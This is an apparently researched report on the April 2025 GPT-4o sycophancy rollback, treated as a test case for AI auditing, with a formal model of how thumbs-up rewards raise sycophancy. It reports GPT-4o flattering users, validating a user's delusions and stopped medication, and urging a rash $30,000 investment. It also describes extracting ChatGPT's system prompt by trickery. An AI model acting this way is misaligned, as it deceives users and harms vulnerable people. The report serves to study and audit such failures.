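# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a test of AI auditing methods

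## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chat product, until August 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the existing version with an updated one. Users complained almost at once that the new version praised them and agreed with them to an absurd degree. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user where accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. By 29 April, OpenAI had restored the earlier version. The company published two accounts of the failure, known as postmortems, on 29 April and 2 May. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

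OpenAI named a cause in its postmortems, which makes the incident a test case for AI auditing. Someone who investigates the model without reading the postmortems can check their findings against OpenAI's explanation. A black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it requires little more than a user account. Model diffing systematically searches for differences between two models, in what they write or in their internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from prompt to answer). A probe is a simple classifier, or a direction in the space of those activations, that an investigator can use to tell whether a concept such as flattery is present. Data attribution traces a behaviour to the training examples that produced it, which requires access to OpenAI's training data.

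### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its second, much longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI told users little about what had changed. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories (facts about a user that ChatGPT carries over between conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, meant to make it more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. OpenAI released no new benchmark scores with the update, and it considered the improvements too hard to quantify, as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on launch day.

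Altman quickly admitted the problem. By 26 April he had said that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). On 27 April he blamed more than one update, writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying (post reproduced in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI says it's fixing the 'annoying' new ChatGPT personality*, 2025).

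OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, about three days after the update had reached all ChatGPT users, they began a full rollback. OpenAI explained that this took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back first, overnight, and The Decoder reported that paying users were to follow later on 29 April.

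### What users saw

In the best-known example, a Reddit user jokingly presented ChatGPT with a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog post by the developer Simon Willison (2025), quotes the reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius", and described it as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the Reddit post's title, which Willison also quotes, ChatGPT recommended putting $30,000 into the business, which goes beyond flattery to encouraging a rash decision.

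Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several more serious cases. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, the model began insisting that the user was a messenger from God.

The sycophancy looked milder in everyday use. Sharon Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline, and it called her material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She wrote in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

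These are anecdotes, and users deliberately prompted some of them. People on X and Reddit had started baiting the model into ridiculous answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and the model replied that "you might actually be closer to that than you realize". A screenshot like that proves the model could produce the answer, but not how often it did so or whether the previous version would have answered differently.

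OpenAI described the behaviour more broadly than most of the jokes did. Besides flattery, it listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and it linked these to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. Neither postmortem includes a transcript or a rate for any of these behaviours. The list is still a better guide for designing a test than the viral screenshots, because a test that counts compliments would miss a reply that agrees with an angry user's worst interpretation of a quarrel without complimenting them.

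### How OpenAI builds an update

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, the phase that turns a pre-trained base model into an assistant. The base model has learned to continue text from a vast body of writing. In the first step of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models.

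The model then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts. A reward signal can be anything that produces a score. OpenAI's considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Engineers give each signal a weight in the total. The choice of signals and weights shapes the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI calls finding the right set a difficult question.

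An update usually bundles many changes of this sort. Engineers test the changes one at a time, combine the ones that look good into a single model, and evaluate that model for launch. For the April update, OpenAI lists changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, "among others". One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company cites in its explanation of what went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that is weak evidence about the combination, because two changes that are harmless separately can push the model's behavior too far in the same direction when combined.

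Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The New York Times, 2025). They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The version that shipped was called HH internally. According to To Vima, people involved in training GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of head-to-head comparisons between slightly different answers and trained updates on their preferences, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not the only way users' tastes influenced the model.

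### Why the review let it through

OpenAI's main checks before a launch were offline evaluations, safety evaluations, A/B tests, and hands-on testing by experts, and only the experts objected to the April update.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a candidate model on prepared prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI says the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process. It is hard to attribute this gap to a lack of available methods, because Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. Some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI was not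 running one.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they tested mostly for direct harm by a malicious user. Someone who shares a bad business plan or a delusion isn't malicious, and a sycophantic reply harms the person asking. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, which are close to the medication case above, but it has not said how the update scored. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Two further checks, one for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and one for weaknesses that red teams find by attacking the model, apply to frontier models or risky new products, and OpenAI had expected this to be "a fairly subtle update".

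In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new model and compares how they respond to it. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. HH won, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But flattery would be expected to improve these same measures. The company had also just added thumbs data to the training rewards, so an A/B test that counted thumbs partly measured whether the model had learned what it was trained on. OpenAI concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

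The A/B test may have accurately measured what people liked. The backlash came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither postmortem reports that average ratings fell after the launch. If most users enjoyed HH, a larger A/B test with the same metrics would have supported the same mistaken launch with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to a candidate model and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, a step it calls a "vibe check". According to the New York Times, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran this check, and a member of the team said that HH felt off because it pushed to prolong conversations and gave users exaggerated approval.

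The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts can just about be reconciled, since OpenAI also says there had been discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a chat channel is not a formal flag. But OpenAI describes only vague unease among its experts, while the employees' account implies that the experts had identified the problem before launch. This matters for auditing because, if the employees are right, skilled testers could detect and identify the behaviour just by using the model, with no special tools.

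OpenAI launched anyway because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI's models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy under its Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results are good, and to try an opt-in "alpha" phase with users. Three months later, Georgetown Law observed that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

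### The change to the system prompt

OpenAI did not publish the instructions it edited on the night of 27 April. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to output its system prompt before and after the edit, and Willison (2025) posted a comparison. The old prompt contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". OpenAI replaced this with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" and added an instruction to show professionalism and "grounded honesty". Most of the rest stayed the same. Both versions, which appear side by side in CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), limit the model to one follow-up question and direct it to search for pictures in most cases instead of generating them.

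OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about the user's "vibe" had not caused the sycophancy, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Willison had at first believed the line was the cause, and he added a correction after OpenAI's confirmation. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, had encouraged the mistaken explanation by posting that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote.

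Independent evidence supports the correction. *ChatGPT-04-16-2025* (elder-plinius, 2025), a copy of the prompt dated 16 April, already includes the instruction to match the user's vibe, more than a week before the rollout. The instruction may have made the sycophancy worse, but because it was there before the update, it can't by itself explain what changed. All of this evidence relies on text that the model recited when tricked into it, though the copies agree closely with each other. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and a company can't simply switch it off. OpenAI's actions fit that view, since it edited the prompt on Sunday and then replaced the model on Monday.

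The first outside diagnosis of the incident was wrong about the cause. It was based on a plausible difference between a "before" and an "after", but the comparison didn't include a prompt from before the update.

### The version that came back

The model that OpenAI restored was known internally as GG. It dated from 27 March 2025, when OpenAI's release notes described it as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Altman had complained on 27 April about the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions he meant. They report that OpenAI went back to it anyway because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company would have lost by restoring an older version. The Wall Street Journal's reporters also write that the model "remained sycophantic" after the rollback. Neither newspaper gives a measurement, so it is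 unclear how much GG and HH differed in sycophancy.

This makes GG an awkward baseline for an auditor. The differences between HH and GG can explain at most the jump in sycophancy in April, and comparing the two versions won't reveal any sycophancy they share.

Outside researchers usually test models through the API, an interface that lets software send prompts directly and in bulk. GG was available there as "chatgpt-4o-latest", but reports conflict on whether HH ever was. The Decoder wrote that this name continued to point to the most recent ChatGPT model, which would mean HH. Neowin wrote on launch day that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. Neowin is more likely to be right, because its statement is about this particular update, while The Decoder's reads like a description of the general rule. If so, outsiders could reach HH only through the chat window,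 and only for a few days.

### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o at the same time, but so many users protested that it soon restored the model for paying subscribers, some of whom preferred its warmth.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that the model would be removed on 13 February, and gave as a reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). People briefed on the decision gave The Wall Street Journal another reason, that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT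 until 3 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

In November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API on 17 February 2026. In its list of upcoming shutdowns, OpenAI gives 14 January 2027 as the last day for two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024. Both versions were released months before GG or HH existed.

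## What OpenAI said caused it, and what would count as finding the cause

OpenAI gave two different explanations of the failure in four days. On 29 April it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May it came closer to describing a mechanism, saying that several training changes had shipped together, that one of them added a new reward, and that the reward that had kept sycophancy down lost influence. An experiment could confirm one of these claims and refute another, so an auditor comparing a finding with OpenAI's account has to know which claim the finding bears on.

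### The claims and their hedges

The claim about short-term feedback is the vaguest. Thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side choices and A/B results are all short-term feedback, and OpenAI didn't specify which it meant, though it had mentioned thumbs clicks in the previous sentence. The claim implies that people who enjoy a flattering answer when they read it should enjoy such answers less after a few weeks of them. OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it published no measurement of how satisfaction had changed.

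OpenAI's 2 May account lists "candidate improvements" in the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Its "early assessment" is that each of them "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". This leaves open the possibility that any given change played no part. If the changes caused the problem only in combination, no single one was responsible, because removing any of them might have prevented it. To test the changes fully, engineers would need a version of the model for every combination, which means eight versions for the three named changes, doubling with each unnamed one.

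Most retellings include the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI introduced it with the words "For example", as one change that may have contributed. The company added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", "likely amplifying the shift we saw", which is a smaller role than starting the shift.

It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs data was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee. Lowe took OpenAI's post to mean that the company had used a thumbs reward for the first time, and he thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Willison read the post the same way and was surprised, because OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. But on 29 April OpenAI had described thumbs feedback in the present tense, as one of the ways it teaches its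 models. And in its release note for an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it was "experimenting with new research methods based on user feedback", including in that update.

Both readings can be true if OpenAI had already used thumbs data in some other way, such as choosing good conversations for the model to imitate, and only began using it as a reward in April. Comparing HH, the withdrawn April version, with GG, the March version that replaced it, would show only what April added if training on thumbs data had already influenced GG.

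In the central claim of its 2 May account, OpenAI says it believes the changes in aggregate "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what this signal measures, how it was built or what weight it had. The signal's influence could have fallen even if its own weight stayed the same. Suppose the total score is a weighted sum, and the primary signal is at first the only signal, with a weight of 1. If engineers add a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.5, the primary signal's share of the total weight falls from all of it to two thirds.

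That arithmetic applies to the thumbs reward. It is harder to see how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal, and OpenAI didn't explain it. The primary signal may come from a model trained on older conversations, which would score unfamiliar ones less reliably. This is a guess that neither post supports or rules out.

OpenAI hedged most on memory. It had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy "in some cases" but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases" sycophancy. OpenAI was adjusting memory in the update, but memory is also a product feature. ChatGPT can draw on what it has saved about a user while it answers, so memory could make replies more sycophantic even if the model's weights stayed the same. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* similarly predicts that a model with memory of a user can better identify which answers will please them. The claim about memory was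 the easiest for an ordinary user to check while HH was live, by asking the same questions with memory on and then off.

### The New York Times account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account. On Monday 28 April, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. They reviewed what had gone into HH and found that "the culprit" was giving too much weight in training to the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked.

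Both accounts blame OpenAI for giving user approval too much weight. They could even be describing the same change, since weights are relative and giving too much to one signal may be the same act as weakening another. But the Times reports the discovery of a single cause, user feedback, that produced the shift. OpenAI published an early assessment listing several causes, in which user feedback amplified the shift.

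The phrase "exchanges that users liked" is also less specific than "thumbs reward". It could refer to the reward, or to a set of well-rated conversations that engineers gave the model to imitate. An auditor would look for the reward in how responses were scored, and for the conversations in the training examples.

One retraining run would provide strong evidence about which account is right. Engineers would keep HH's heavy weighting of user feedback but remove the memory changes and the fresher data. If the Times is right, the resulting model should be about as sycophantic as HH. If the changes caused the problem only in combination, the model should be clearly less sycophantic.

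The Times account appeared seven months after OpenAI's, so it may draw on a longer investigation, or it may be a neater account of the same one. Its sources are current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval, so its overlap with the postmortems isn't independent confirmation. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, also pointed to feedback, telling Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in how it used it, as quoted by Georgetown Law. User feedback is therefore the best-supported part of the published cause, and the contributions of memory and fresher data are the least supported.

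Other writers soon dropped OpenAI's hedges. On 30 April The Decoder reported OpenAI as saying that it had skewed the model's reinforcement learning by giving too much influence to immediate thumbs-up signals. OpenAI's first post hadn't gone that far, and its second came out two days later. In July Georgetown Law stated as fact that OpenAI had put heavier weights on user satisfaction, and called the result reward hacking, which means that a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Both may be right, but an auditor who checks findings against a summary like these will be using a firmer claim than OpenAI made.

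| Claim | Wording | Evidence published with it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term feedback counted for too much (OpenAI, 29 April) | "focused too much on short-term feedback" | None beyond the statement | Users who got flattering answers for weeks stay just as satisfied |
| Several changes combined to cause it (OpenAI, 2 May) | "may have played a part" | A statement that each change looked good alone, without scores | One change, added to GG's recipe by itself, produces the whole increase |
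| The thumbs reward contributed (OpenAI, 2 May) | "likely amplifying the shift we saw" | A general remark that feedback can favour agreement, without rates | Users give no more thumbs-ups to agreement than to correction, or HH retrained without the reward is just as sycophantic |
| The primary reward lost influence (OpenAI, 2 May) | "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" | No weights and no description of the signal | The primary signal scores flattering answers as highly as honest ones, or had the same influence on GG and HH |
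| Memory made it worse for some users (OpenAI, 2 May) | "in some cases" | No cases; OpenAI reports no evidence of a broad effect | Replies are equally sycophantic with memory on and off, even for users with long histories |
| Liked exchanges had too much weight (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) | "weighted too heavily" | Reporting based on staff interviews | HH retrained with a lower weight on those exchanges is just as sycophantic |

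### What OpenAI has released to back this up

Neither postmortem includes an ablation, which would mean retraining the model with one component of the training removed to see whether the behaviour changes. They also provide no reward weights, samples of the feedback data or checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) for others to examine. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* says OpenAI explained its launch decision fairly well but the origin of the behaviour much less well. It quotes a commentator, John Pressman, who said OpenAI's post was better than nothing but had "simply not enough detail" to distinguish a deployment mistake from something far worse.

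Three months later the position had not changed. Georgetown Law's list of open questions included how the April update had scored on OpenAI's own safety metrics, and what the company had changed in the model's parameters and training data after the rollback. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries added an account of the war room, but gave no numbers on how the teams had weighted anything.

OpenAI's promised remedies offer little indirect evidence about the cause. On 29 April the company promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback. The improvements it listed on 2 May cover testing, approval and communication, but not changes to the thumbs reward. Announcing the removal of that reward would at least have shown how confident OpenAI was in its diagnosis.

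Two other kinds of document, system cards and court records, could contain more about the cause. OpenAI publishes system cards, which report on its safety testing, for big new launches. By that rule the April update would not have had one, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle, but the company could still discuss the episode in a later model's card. OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents. A table of reward weights in a court filing would be better evidence about the cause than anything in the two posts.

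### The increase in April and the sycophancy already there

OpenAI wrote that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, and GG was one of them, so the signal was at best a partial check.

OpenAI's published explanation covers the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH, but not the sycophancy GG already had. Suppose GG went along with a user's false statement in 30 out of 100 trials and HH did so in 45. (These numbers are invented, since neither OpenAI nor the newspapers gave real ones.) OpenAI's explanation would apply only to the extra 15. An auditor who tested only HH and blamed the thumbs reward for all 45 would be wrong about 30 of them, even though the thumbs reward is part of OpenAI's explanation.

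The other 30 may be older than GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a rush of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI released GG on 27 March, so unless all of those emails arrived in the last few days of the month, an earlier version was already having this effect on some people.

Neither of OpenAI's postmortems explains the underlying level of sycophancy, but its account of how it reviews updates suggests one possible cause. If users prefer flattery, launching the winner of an A/B test favours the more flattering candidate even when every reward signal is well designed, and the effect can build up from one update to the next. The practice wasn't new, since OpenAI had described the August 2024 update as one that its experiments showed users "tend to prefer". OpenAI treats the A/B test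 as a check that failed to catch the problem, but the test may also have been one of the causes. Retraining HH without the thumbs reward would not show whether it was.

### Five levels of recovery

"Finding the cause" can mean anything from noticing flattery to rerunning the training. The later sections judge each auditing method by how far it gets on this scale:

1. Naming the behaviour. The auditor reports that the model agrees with, flatters or validates users where it should not, and covers the less obvious forms, such as encouraging someone's anger.
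2. Tying the behaviour to the update. The auditor shows that the new weights brought the change, and that the system prompt did not.
3. Identifying the training signal. The auditor traces the change to a reward or dataset built from users' approval, as opposed to some other part of training.
4. Identifying the property responsible. The auditor shows what it was about that signal that favoured sycophancy, for example that users give more thumbs-ups to a reply that endorses their mistake than to one that corrects it.
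5. Confirming it by ablation. The auditor retrains the model without the suspected ingredient and finds that the increase disappears.

Users reached the first level within a day or two, at least for flattery. Some capable people failed to reach the second. Willison (2025) at first blamed the system prompt in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, and the mistake persisted after he corrected it. In July, Georgetown Law was still quoting Aidan McLaughlin's remark about a faulty system message.

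The third level is easy to reach by guessing. Anyone who knew in April 2025 that OpenAI trains its models on user feedback, and that people enjoy praise, could have named user feedback as the cause without testing anything. The Decoder's summary of 30 April came close to naming the thumbs reward two days before OpenAI disclosed it. A correct guess is useful to a journalist, but it can't count in a test of auditing methods, because the auditor would have made the same guess whatever the results. To get credit for this level, an auditor needs evidence that would have been different if the sycophancy had come from somewhere else, such as the written examples in supervised fine-tuning.

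By the same standard, OpenAI's published account only names a signal. OpenAI hints at the property responsible when it says that feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses, but it gives no ablation. An auditor who reached the top of the scale would know more about the incident than OpenAI has published in either post, and could not use those posts to check the result, which limits what the case can prove about a method.

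### Who could reach what

Each level needs a different kind of access, and most of the access that existed in April 2025 has gone.

| Group | In April 2025 | Since February 2026 | Highest level within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | GG and then HH in the chat window, HH for five days at most | Saved conversations and screenshots | Naming the behaviour; some evidence that the update brought it |
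| API users | GG in bulk; HH probably never | Older, dated versions of GPT-4o | The same, with much better measurements of GG while it lasted |
| Vetted outsiders | No access to HH that OpenAI has described | Whatever OpenAI agrees to share | Any level, depending on what OpenAI shares |
| OpenAI staff | Weights, rewards, data and the rejected candidates | The same, if OpenAI kept them | Confirming the cause by ablation |

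A member of the public could have roughly separated the two explanations by asking ChatGPT the same questions on 20, 26 and 28 April. The model changed between the first two dates, and the system prompt changed between the last two. Both GG and HH ran with the prompt's line about matching the user's vibe until OpenAI edited it late on 27 April. Hardly anyone would have thought to run this test on 20 April, but people's chat histories may contain similar questions from the right days.

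API users could have examined HH, the 25 April update, only if OpenAI served it through the API. Neowin reported that the update was not yet available to developers, and OpenAI's release notes lend some support to this. OpenAI stated in the 27 March entry that GG, the update released that day, was available in the API as the newest version of "chatgpt-4o-latest", but it didn't mention the API in the 25 April entry.

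OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, though. Willison noted in March that "chatgpt-4o-latest" tended to change without warning, and that OpenAI had announced GG without updating its changelog for developers. Neowin's "not yet" also doesn't rule out that OpenAI added HH over the weekend. If a developer sent the same prompts to "chatgpt-4o-latest" every day that month and logged the responses, a jump in sycophancy after 25 April that vanished by the 30th would be strong evidence that OpenAI had added HH.

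Outside testers had access to GG for much longer. From August 2024, "chatgpt-4o-latest" let developers use the current ChatGPT model, so a tester could have tracked GPT-4o's sycophancy through several updates. Those results would have been the best outside evidence of its underlying level. OpenAI also said in March that it planned to put GG's improvements into a dated version within weeks. That would have given auditors a fixed copy of something close to GG, but both dated versions on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns are older than GG. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, confirms that OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026.

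Even while a model is available, its API name doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 from early October with mid-August results on SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark. GPT-4o had barely changed, but GPT-5 had gone from showing roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive to showing about as large an imbalance in the other direction. An auditor who tested GPT-5 in October to explain what users had seen in August would have been studying a model that behaved in nearly the opposite way. The researchers also tested the chat interface separately, which was sensible because OpenAI's own system prompt and memory operate there.

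API users could investigate a similar update somewhat more easily today. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 records an update to "chat-latest", which points to the newest model that paying ChatGPT users get. Outsiders can therefore send prompts in bulk to a new ChatGPT model and look up the date it changed. But OpenAI says it will regularly update the model behind the name, so outsiders can compare responses from before and after an update only if they have already collected the earlier ones.

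Vetted outsiders are people a company gives early or deeper access, such as external red teams. Under OpenAI's rules, an update it expected to be subtle did not qualify for red teaming. Users in the A/B test tried HH before launch, but they had only ordinary access. Testers in the "alpha" phase that OpenAI later promised would not see the rewards or the data either.

OpenAI's own staff could have reached every level of the scale, possibly without much new training. If they saved the many candidate versions of the April update, they already had something close to a set of ablations and needed only a sycophancy test to run on each one. That might explain how the company could publicly blame short-term feedback on Tuesday when the teams had met on Monday, leaving very little time to retrain anything. It is equally possible that they read through the list of ingredients and picked the most likely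 one. OpenAI hasn't described in either post how it reached its assessment, and the Times reports only that the teams "examined the ingredients".

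## How a thumbs-up reward can produce sycophancy

The thumbs reward is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, even if OpenAI's teams only picked it from a list of what went into the update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves exactly when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic, and a reward built from users' clicks could easily meet the condition. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgments of responses.) The same mathematics shows that quite different training setups can produce the same amount of sycophancy, which makes the cause hard to identify afterwards.

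### What training on a reward does to a behaviour

For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and add that they think it does. The starting model (the model before reinforcement learning) agrees in some of its responses and corrects the user in the rest. Each response has a reward, r, and a value, g, which is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The average of g is the rate of agreement.

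Engineers usually train for a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from what the starting model would have written. A number β, the optimisation strength, sets the terms of this trade: the larger β is, the further the model moves for the same reward. At the optimum, the probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr) and divided by a constant, Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The central result follows in a few lines of algebra:

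new rate − old rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. Z is always positive, so the rate of agreement rises when the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. The formula also applies to any other behaviour that someone can score, such as response length or emoji use.

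Because g is either 0 or 1 here, the formula simplifies to:

new rate − old rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the old rate, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the starting model becomes certain either way, because this kind of training only reweights responses that the model already gives. A reward that favors flattery can therefore have little effect on a model that almost never accepts a wrong date for a famous battle, but a much larger effect on one whose answers vary about the merits of a business plan.

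When optimisation is weak (β is small), e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. The reward gap is the average reward of responses that agree with the user's false belief minus that of responses that correct it. A positive gap therefore raises sycophancy, and a negative gap lowers it. This approximation is the most useful version for an auditor with access to the reward, who can estimate the gap from a batch of responses without training anything.

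Under strong optimisation, the sign of the gap in average reward can be a misleading guide to whether the model will become more sycophantic, because e^(βr) grows so fast that a few very high rewards outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while one correction in ten gets 5 and the rest get 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 0.1, say) makes the model agree more. At β = 1, the rare high-reward corrections outweigh the rest, and the model agrees less. Conversely, a reward that favours correction on average can still increase sycophancy if a few flattering replies score far above everything else.

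### One rate, several possible causes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, β is 1, and the reward is constant within each group, so that all agreeing responses earn one amount and all correcting responses another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e raised to the power of the reward gap. (The 30% is the rate before reinforcement learning. It isn't GG's rate, since GG had already been through that stage.)

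Suppose the primary reward signal has a gap of −1.0, so that training on it alone lowers the sycophancy rate to 13.6%. When engineers combine reward signals, the total gap is the weighted sum of the individual gaps. Adding one change that contributes +0.6 raises the total gap to −0.4 and the rate to 22.3%. A second change of the same size raises the gap to +0.2 and the rate to 34.4%.

Suppose the engineers reject any candidate that agrees with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. Each change passes this test by itself, with a 22.3% agreement rate, but the two together fail it, at 34.4%. Their effects on the reward add up, with no special interaction, and together outweigh the primary signal.

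This is one way to read OpenAI's remark about changes tipping the scales when combined. If this reading is right, each change might have passed a sycophancy test on its own, and OpenAI would have needed to test the combined model.

Different recipes can produce the same final rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify the recipe. A single change worth +1.2 also gives 34.4%, as does halving the primary signal's gap to −0.5 and adding a change worth +0.7. The last column of the table shows what would happen in each case if engineers retrained the model without the thumbs reward.

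| Recipe | Total reward gap | Rate of agreement | Rate without the thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −1.0 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Primary signal, thumbs reward (+0.6) | −0.4 | 22.3% | 13.6% |
| Primary signal, thumbs reward (+0.6), another change (+0.6) | +0.2 | 34.4% | 22.3% |
| Primary signal, thumbs reward (+1.2) | +0.2 | 34.4% | 13.6% |
| Halved primary signal (−0.5), thumbs reward (+0.7) | +0.2 | 34.4% | 20.6% |

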